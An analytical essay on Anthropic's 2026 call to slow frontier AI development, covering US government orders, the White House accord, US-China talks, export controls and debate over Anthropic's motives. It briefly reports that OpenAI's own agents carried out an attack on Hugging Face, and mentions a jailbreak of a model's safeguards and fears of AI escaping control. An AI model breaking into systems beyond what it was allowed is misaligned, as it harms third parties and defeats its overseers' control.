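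In the December post, Amodei also describes a scenario he considers more realistic than a global pause. Democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's power. AI development would slow worldwide without any agreement between the two sides, so neither would have a right to inspect the other. But in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if it could verify that the others had done so. In Amodei's scenario, that condition would probably never be met, and any slowdown by Anthropic would have to come from its own decisions or from American law.

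## What have governments done, and would China take part?

On 2 June 2026, two days before Anthropic published its June post, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government review new frontier AI models for up to 30 days before release. This was a much lighter approach than the one Anthropic proposed. Companies were free to refuse, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

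The administration gave Anthropic's call no official support, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese analysis from mid-June. David Sacks, who had left the White House but still co-chaired the president's science council, argued that a company that compared frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it was really asking the government to protect its position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step towards a larger role for government, but he also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

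### The order of 12 June

The day after that essay appeared, the government blocked two models without any such safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access for everyone who was not a US national, including people living in the United States and the company's foreign employees.

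The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said other companies' models also had the capability it exposed. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

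On 26 June the administration let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5, but kept blocking Fable 5 without explaining why. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Officials had also pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. One executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime", The Next Web reported. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, thought it would hurt companies far more than anything Biden had planned. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government had legitimate worries but was probably overreacting. Companies wanted a formal process, but some feared the government would retaliate if they pressed for one. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

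Neither measure limits how fast a company develops AI. The executive order applies to models a company has already built and wants to release, and the Commerce order governed who could use two finished models. Anthropic could still train successors to those two models, and its American staff could still use them for research, the activity that worried Favaro and Clark. A company that has to keep a model off the market may have more chips free for research. The measures could have slowed development as a side effect, since lost sales make training harder to pay for and Anthropic's foreign researchers presumably lost a useful tool for a while.

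The episode did show that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within days, without a new law. Researchers at Fudan University joked that Trump and his Commerce Secretary might have read the pause proposal closely and decided to act while there was still time. Other governments also learned that the US may cut off their citizens' access without warning, which will make it harder for them to trust a US-led watchdog of the kind Hassabis and Altman proposed in July.

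### The White House accord

The administration dealt with development more directly on 29 September, two and a half weeks after the leading companies said they wanted to slow down. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories endorsed "four layers of controls and audits" for each company, with safeguards including independent evaluators and board oversight.

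Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Connor Martin, the former Treasury official, argued that it compels nobody to do anything in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord meets none of these conditions. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Martin notes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Martin compared the accord to the voluntary commitments the Biden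 administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed.

Martin's second criticism, which would apply even to a better text, is that the accord did not change companies' financial incentives. A company will move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety only if safety work pays as well as making models more capable, or if accidents become very expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it was under heavy pressure to sell better models.

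Martin is clearly right about the wording. The point about incentives is a little too strong, since Anthropic postponed a training run two months later without being legally required to. But the other signatories did not do the same, and nobody could accuse them of breaking the accord by continuing.

The accord added two signatories, Meta and Nvidia. Meta had not joined the September endorsements, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that other companies use to train their models. Goldstein had argued in June that nobody could enforce a pause without the chip industry, so Nvidia's signature might have been valuable if it had come with a promise to help track chips.

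### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an agreement among governments on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction.

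This warning closely resembles Anthropic's, but the Compact would not limit the pace of development. Its main advantage is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. Independent checks are probably the part most worth pushing for, because an agreement to slow down would need them too.

### Anthropic's wish for an American lead

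Favaro and Clark wrote about "multiple countries" without naming China, but Anthropic had discussed China directly three weeks earlier in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies tighten export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, they fail to act, China catches up or nearly does, and authoritarian governments help set the rules for AI. The paper came out on the second day of Trump's state visit to China, which left researchers at Fudan University (2026) optimistic about long-term cooperation on AI.

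Anthropic believes that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. In Anthropic's view, Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three.

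In June Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He supported two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

Anthropic gave two safety reasons for wanting the US to keep a lead over China. It argued that a close race pushes companies to release models too early and makes governments afraid to regulate. This is plausible, but the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they would still be in a close race with one another even if China fell far behind. Anthropic also claimed that talks with China about safety have the best prospects "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but gave no example of a negotiation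 in which such an advantage had helped.

Amodei's September essay suggests a better reason for export controls, which is that they could make a slowdown possible without China's agreement. The larger the American lead, the longer American companies can delay without being overtaken, and the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain is almost exactly the lead Anthropic wants.

But slowing down uses up the lead. If the United States is 18 months ahead and slows down enough to delay its progress by a year, its lead shrinks to six months, and Anthropic itself argues that a race that close is dangerous. If China has not agreed to anything by then, the American companies will have to speed up again or accept being overtaken. They will also have less bargaining power than they had at the start.

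### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. Expectations were modest. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was doubtful, as its title suggests, but did not rule out the possibility. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, did not expect a treaty, but wanted the two governments to talk about losing control of AI and start discussing how to slow its development.

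Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' published accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China was vaguer about the dialogue, saying that the countries "can continue" to talk and would jointly prevent the misuse of AI. It also said that "AI must be kept under human control." In the passages Lonergan quotes, neither government mentions slowing down.

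CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the two leaders left their competition over technology unresolved.

The incident channel resembles the hotlines Anthropic suggested in May, but it connects governments instead of companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might well have suspected the US government,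 and American officials could not have explained what happened until that week was over. A hotline would help only if companies watched their agents closely and quickly told their government when something went wrong.

Lonergan argues that none of this is arms control, because the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and neither can be verified or enforced. They are better described as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to avoid misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. These measures can make an accidental war less likely, but they don't require developers in either country to train fewer models.

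Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that neither country will launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. It extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. The promise was fairly easy to make, because no government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its behalf, whereas slowing AI development would mean giving up something that both governments want.

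In the same interview, Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with the military pledge, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### McGuire's case for pressure first

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on the day of the September summit, he wrote that the United States and China will eventually need an agreement on dangerous AI models, but that one is "exceedingly unlikely" now.

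McGuire's argument is based on the history of arms control. Most arms treaties between Washington and Moscow set equal limits at a time when the two sides already had about the same strength. SALT II, START and New START set identical ceilings on the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. SALT I, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but did not limit how many warheads each could carry, an area in which the United States was ahead. The two countries agreed to restrict nuclear tests only after each had carried out a great many.

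The INF Treaty of 1987, by contrast, favoured the United States. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles, and the treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, in which the Americans had a large advantage. McGuire says Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire knows of no case in which the weaker side accepted limits on a vital technology while it still thought it could win, or in which the stronger side signed away its overall lead.

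AI currently fits neither pattern. McGuire puts American developers six months to a year ahead, so the two countries are not equal, but China still believes it can overtake the United States. They would therefore find it hard to agree on what the June post meant by stopping "under the same conditions". China would have little reason to stop on the same date as the United States while it was behind, and the United States would not want to wait for China to catch up.

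McGuire advises the United States to change China's expectations before negotiating, by taking steps that convince Beijing it cannot catch up, so that it prefers an early deal to a worse one later. Meanwhile, the two governments can exchange views on the risks. The full title of McGuire's earlier article, *How Trump should approach AI talks with China*, describes the plan as targeted dialogue and maximum pressure. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes McGuire on the kind of agreement he has in mind, which would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

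Brookings objects that this turns a conversation about risk into an arms control negotiation. The objection is good for the near term. Two governments can warn each other about rogue agents or terrorists without settling who is ahead, and they may stop talking if every meeting becomes an attempt to limit one side's technology. But talks confined to accidents and misuse would not produce the slowdown Anthropic wants.

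McGuire's history only partly supports Anthropic's claim about a large lead. The INF Treaty fits the claim, but most of the other treaties came about when the parties were roughly equal. A lead of a year or two could leave the countries too unequal for a balanced treaty without being large enough to make China give up.

Timing is also a problem. Gorbachev reached his conclusion after about four decades of arms racing, while people inside the AI companies forecast self-building AI in only a year or two. Chinese leaders would have to accept defeat within that time, while Chinese models keep improving quickly in absolute terms. If they came to believe they were about to lose something vital, they might try harder to steal American models before considering a treaty.

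A more basic reason to doubt the argument is that a lead in AI may not make a country safer, as a lead in missiles does. If an AI system might escape its developers' control, building it first could harm the country that built it. Both countries would then have a reason to slow down whoever was ahead. McGuire answers that both governments rank leadership above reducing risk, and so far they have behaved that way. A serious accident could change those priorities much faster than export controls could.

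### Would tighter export controls help?

The US government tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Rhodium Group's study *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, the new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in foreign data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries where smuggling is common, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Anthropic had asked for the restriction on renting chips in May.

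Rhodium divides the debate into two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that AI able to build its own successors could give a decisive lead to whoever develops it first. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own developers only if it slows China's too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others play down self-improving AI. They argue that strict controls would push China to make its own chips instead of continuing to depend on American ones.

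Rhodium estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under each policy.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every case. Huang argues that it does have an effect. In the worst case for strict controls, they cause Chinese chipmaking to succeed when it would otherwise have stayed weak. The American advantage in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy, so strict controls have gained the United States nothing by that year. They still give it a much larger advantage in 2027, which matters more to anyone who expects AI to take over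 AI research by 2028. People who expect this to take until the 2030s have much less reason to favour strict controls.

These ratios compare computing power rather than capability, and more efficient algorithms could let Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding such algorithms takes a lot of compute. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover methods that Chinese developers copy from abroad.

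The evidence that controls are already pushing China towards self-reliance is mixed. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, while they try to build their own chips. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, an agreement will be harder to check, because inspectors will no longer be able to use American sales records to work out how many chips China has.

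A larger lead gives the United States more time in any case, but it helps bring about an agreement only if Washington will give something up in return. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends using "the threat of throttling" to obtain limits on both countries. The threat works only if the United States will withdraw it once China complies. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China has no reason to sign and a strong reason to build its own chips faster.

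Anthropic's proposals are weakest on how to get China to take part. In May it wanted a lead that it expected to grow, and offered China nothing in exchange for slowing down. Amodei's June coalition would let outsiders earn access to its chips and other benefits. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which for the Chinese Communist Party would mean giving up methods it already uses to stay in power. China would have to concede much less if it were offered chips in return for inspections and a shared limit on training. That deal would also hurt Anthropic, because some of the chips would go to its competitors.

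### How China sees it

Chinese officials have acknowledged some of AI's dangers for years. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. But in its latest five-year plan, the government calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI at the centre. China can pursue both safety and technological leadership if safety means keeping people in charge of weapons and preventing misuse, but the two goals conflict if it means developing AI more slowly.

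The most detailed Chinese response to Anthropic comes from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who do not speak for the government. They understood the June post to mean that a pause would need both the United States and China, and thought one was very unlikely. They argued that compliance would be hard to check and that models would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. They also argued that start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement among the large companies, and that no major state wants to restrict its own capabilities.

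They also questioned whether Anthropic was the right company to lead the effort. It had supplied models for classified American government networks, and the Financial Times had reported that six of its engineers were helping the National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations. Its two limits on military work rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the researchers think these limits mainly protect people in the United States. In their other paper, on Anthropic's governance framework, they interpret the coalition of democracies and the tighter export controls as attempts to repair the company's relations with the Trump administration. In February, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military use.

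Like Goldstein, the researchers wrongly wrote that Anthropic had warned of self-improving AI within two years, and they wrongly accused it of urging its competitors to halt. But their doubts about Anthropic as a convenor are hard to dismiss. A Chinese official who had read Anthropic's May paper would have good reason to think that the company wanted China to slow down whether or not anyone else did. That official would find it easier to accept inspectors from a neutral country, or a body that both governments had helped to set up.

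They objected mainly to a pause led by companies, which they feared could become a tool of competition between states. They were more hopeful about talks between governments, as their colleagues had been after Trump's May visit. The new dialogue is therefore a better place to raise pacing than anything Anthropic could organise, although neither government has yet said it intends to.

China may also restrict AI for its own reasons. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, although Chinese companies have usually let anyone download them. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Party as well as to international security. Closed models would make an agreement easier, since a government can recall or limit a model that runs only on its own companies'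 computers. But closed models are also harder for foreigners to study, and a rule about who may download a model, like Washington's June orders, does not affect how fast companies build the next one.

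## Is the call a sincere warning or a commercial strategy?

Three days before it published the June post, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which gave the Fudan University researchers another reason to be suspicious. In late May investors had put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft prospectus, which gave it "the option to go public".

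Critics have accused Anthropic of promoting its shares, seeking rules that suit it better than its competitors, trying to freeze a race it was winning, and not acting on its own warning. These charges are not entirely consistent, because a company that wants to freeze the race needs the pause to happen, while one that only wants publicity is better off without it.

### Publicity for the listing

Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, made the first charge on the day the post came out. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), he accepted that the productivity gains were probably real, but called publicising them "a more calculated move" to convince investors that Anthropic led the field and needed huge, continuing funding. Besides the timing, the best evidence for this is that most of the post is about how good Claude has become.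 Futurism reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the post a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had warned of losing control but shown only faster coding under human control.

In April, about six weeks before the June post, Sam Altman also accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, but he was talking about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Altman compared this to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). By August OpenAI had decided that its own unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, so Anthropic's warning about Mythos was probably more than a sales pitch.

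Anthropic can reply that it had long been giving such warnings. It told Axios about "early signs" of AI building itself on 7 May, before the funding round and the filing. This doesn't prove much, since companies prepare for a listing months in advance. The company's early history is better evidence. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the founders believed in 2021 that powerful AI would arrive whatever they did, and that careful developers therefore had to stay at the frontier. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, so it is very unlikely that it was already preparing for a trillion-dollar listing.

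So Anthropic didn't invent the danger in 2026 to sell shares, but its warnings may have been good for business from the start. The State of AI argues that for five years, talking about existential risk had very little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from its competitors.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage, in October 2025. Responding to an essay by Jack Clark about fear of AI, he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". For political background, Axios' *New AI battle* reports that the White House wanted to ban state AI laws for ten years. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and later endorsed a major AI bill in California.

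Sacks had left that job by June 2026 but still advised Trump, and he repeated the charge in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarises the charge as saying that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences in the United States.

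Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The framework Anthropic published in June supports his claim, because it exempts small developers by setting minimum levels of revenue and research spending. The compute threshold it recommended also supports him, since a higher one would have exempted more Claude models.

But the exemptions answer only part of the charge, because they protect small companies only while they stay small. A challenger trying to catch up with the leaders must eventually cross the threshold, and would then find the rules harder to follow than the leaders do, especially if it releases open-weight models. Such rules could keep the leading group small even if every member dislikes them.

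Kahn thought this was a worthwhile tradeoff and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison slightly favors Amodei, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

### Freezing the race

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered in the SiliconANGLE article whether Anthropic wanted a freeze to gain time against its rivals or just to stay ahead of them. He thought a freeze would help the company keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. Leo Fan, founder of the computing start-up Cysic, argued similarly in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement* that a pause only a few labs could carry out starts to look like a competitive moat.

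The pause would bind Anthropic too, but it would not necessarily be a sacrifice for the company in the lead. That company would keep selling the best product, no rival could overtake it, and it would save the cost of training its next model.

Anthropic has bet an enormous amount of money on continued AI progress. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not customers want the computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A long pause would wreck that plan, which makes it less likely that Anthropic secretly wants one for profit. It also gives people a good reason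 to doubt that the company would stop when the time came.

If Anthropic wanted to protect a lead, it should have become less keen on slowing down when the lead shrank. Mowshowitz thought the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because people disliked several of its models. Yet in September Amodei went from wanting an option to slow down to urging an immediate slowdown. That is odd behaviour for a leader protecting its position, though it would suit a company that wanted time to catch up. Mueller's question allows for both motives, so the suspicion can't be tested by asking who was ahead.

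### New models after the call

In February, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 9 June, five days after the post, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. It had released Opus 5 by August and Fable 5.2 by November. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an older complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then pushed it.

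Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The State of AI reports that Coxon nevertheless considers Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving.

Anthropic's June releases are poor evidence that the call was insincere. The company had said it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and none of them had done so. It would have released Fable 5 whether it feared the race or only claimed to.

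Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release is more informative, because the company gave up sales, though it's hard to know how many. Mills notes that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much compute it would need, so it might have struggled to serve everyone anyway.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic paid "a real and continuing price" for a safety position that spring. This presumably refers to the dispute over its limits on military surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led the Department of War to label it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal court largely sided with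 Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose business over a principle. But that principle concerned military use of AI, and people who would give up a government contract over surveillance might still refuse to give up the lead in AI development.

### What each explanation predicts

An act is evidence of a company's motives only if a sincere company is more or less likely to do it than a cynical one. Consider someone who initially thinks sincerity and cynicism are equally likely. If a sincere company would postpone a training run 60% of the time and a cynical one 20% of the time, a postponement should raise that person's estimate of the chance of sincerity from 50% to 75%. If both would certainly have released Fable 5, the release should not change the estimate. These percentages are made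 up, but the same reasoning explains why most of what Anthropic did between June and December is weak evidence of its motives.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Cost to Anthropic | Would a purely commercial company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Asked for the option to pause | Almost none | Yes |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Yes |
| June | Offered financial backing for a law on testing models | Some money | Yes, if the law hurt rivals more |
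| 12 September | Urged an immediate slowdown, two months before selling shares | Risk of a lower share price | Less likely |
| September and October | Promised and admitted outside evaluators | Small, plus some unwelcome findings | Possibly |
| 26 October | Listed existential risk in its prospectus | Almost none | Yes |
| 19 November | Listed its shares | None; it raised $81.3 billion | Yes |
| 30 November | Announced a delay to pretraining, a halt to general releases of new frontier models, and a move of staff to safety work | Possibly billions of dollars | Less likely |

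On 10 June the Miami Herald's article proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether its language about slowing down would get past the lawyers and bankers and into the risk factors, the section of a prospectus where a company tells investors what could go wrong. If it did, the article said, "the warning was real". Anthropic did fairly well by that standard. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company's risk factors filled 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

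The warning's inclusion in the prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, however. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a known risk, but they can hardly complain that it listed too many. The State of AI is right that a warning made under legal liability means more than one in a blog post. Still, Anthropic had been issuing public warnings for five years, so its lawyers would have wanted this one in the prospectus whatever its leaders believed.

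The tone is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger, and tried to sound like a normal company. This counts against Enderle's explanation, because leaders who thought that fear sold shares would have had the most reason to emphasize the danger to investors. But Anthropic gave investors a milder warning than it had given the public, which also raises doubts about whether it is entirely sincere.

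Anthropic's stock listing is consistent with either motive. A developer that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safe needs the $81.3 billion reported in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) as much as one that only wants to get rich. Public shareholders will press for growth, but they can't easily force it, so the founders will find it hard to blame them if Anthropic races ahead in 2027. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The directors must also weigh the public benefit against profit.

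Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Nobody can know until the company misses one. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that business pressure would not set the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). He also told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing 90. Such promises are easy to make, but he announced the November measures only eleven days later.

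The cost of the six-week delay to pretraining is hard to estimate. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, a rate of about 19% every six weeks. If the delay set the whole business back by six weeks, revenue in a similar quarter would be about $2.6 billion lower. The true loss is probably much smaller, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and may make up some of the time later.

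Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus already disclosed a delay of more than a month to make the model harder to steal. This may well be the same delay, so it shouldn't count twice. A company that cared only about money would also want to protect its most valuable asset, though it might not have stopped work to do so.

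Even with these reservations, the evidence counts against the idea that Anthropic was only promoting its listing. If that had been its only aim, the company would have avoided alarming the market before the sale and lost interest in slowing down afterwards. Instead, Amodei called for a slowdown in September, AI stocks fell in the following days, and Anthropic took its most expensive steps after it had the money. The $81.3 billion in new funds doesn't explain why the company would want a short delay, even if it can afford one.

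Sincere concern is much harder to distinguish from a long-term strategy of winning customers and influence by being the careful company. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. If he is right, both motives lead to the same actions until safety becomes very expensive. Six weeks is not very expensive for a company worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

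Anthropic may also want to lock in its lead, and this suspicion can't yet be settled because no rival has offered to stop. A good test would be to offer Anthropic a verifiable pause that began only after the others had caught up. Anthropic would lose its lead by accepting, and a refusal without a good safety reason would suggest that Mueller is right.

### Does the motive matter?

A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit, as when a smoke alarm maker warns about house fires. Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, acknowledged that the timing had made people sceptical but thought it would be wrong to dismiss the concerns for that reason. Goldstein thought Anthropic had understated the danger.

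Many people who would gain nothing from a higher Anthropic share price have also said that society may need to slow down. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Because more than half came from outside Anthropic, the concern is much less likely to be one company's marketing. The list is weaker evidence against Sacks, since most of those outsiders work for companies that would also benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

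Motive matters most where outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, such as for its internal productivity figures or its expectation that it would stop if others did. Doubt about the company's sincerity is a good reason to want independent evaluators and binding rules, but it is no reason to reject a slowdown, because an agreement that other parties could verify would hold Anthropic to its word even if the company had been insincere.

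## Would a slowdown make AI safer?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. They wanted labs and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules. Nobody heeded the letter, as the institute noted in its *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's June post.

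In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

That is a good reply about research, but the signatories mainly asked for time to write rules, which people can do without strong models. Still, Anthropic published its first safety policy six months after the letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar ones, and none of the three companies had to stop training to write them.

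### What would people do with the time?

Amodei wants to spend an extra year or two mostly on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. IFP would add defences outside the companies, because it worries that AI may help attackers in fields such as biology faster than anyone can develop countermeasures. Better defences would be useful even if alignment research made no progress.

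Some safety work takes a long time however good the models are. Anthropic's laboratory trials of biological risk did, and so did the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the attack five weeks after OpenAI's admission. They worked from the records of existing models, so they needed time and access rather than a better model.

Other evidence suggests that stronger models help safety research. Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, which earlier models could not have done. This is a reason not to have stopped AI development in 2023, but a much weaker reason not to slow down now, because researchers can keep using today's models for safety work during a slowdown.

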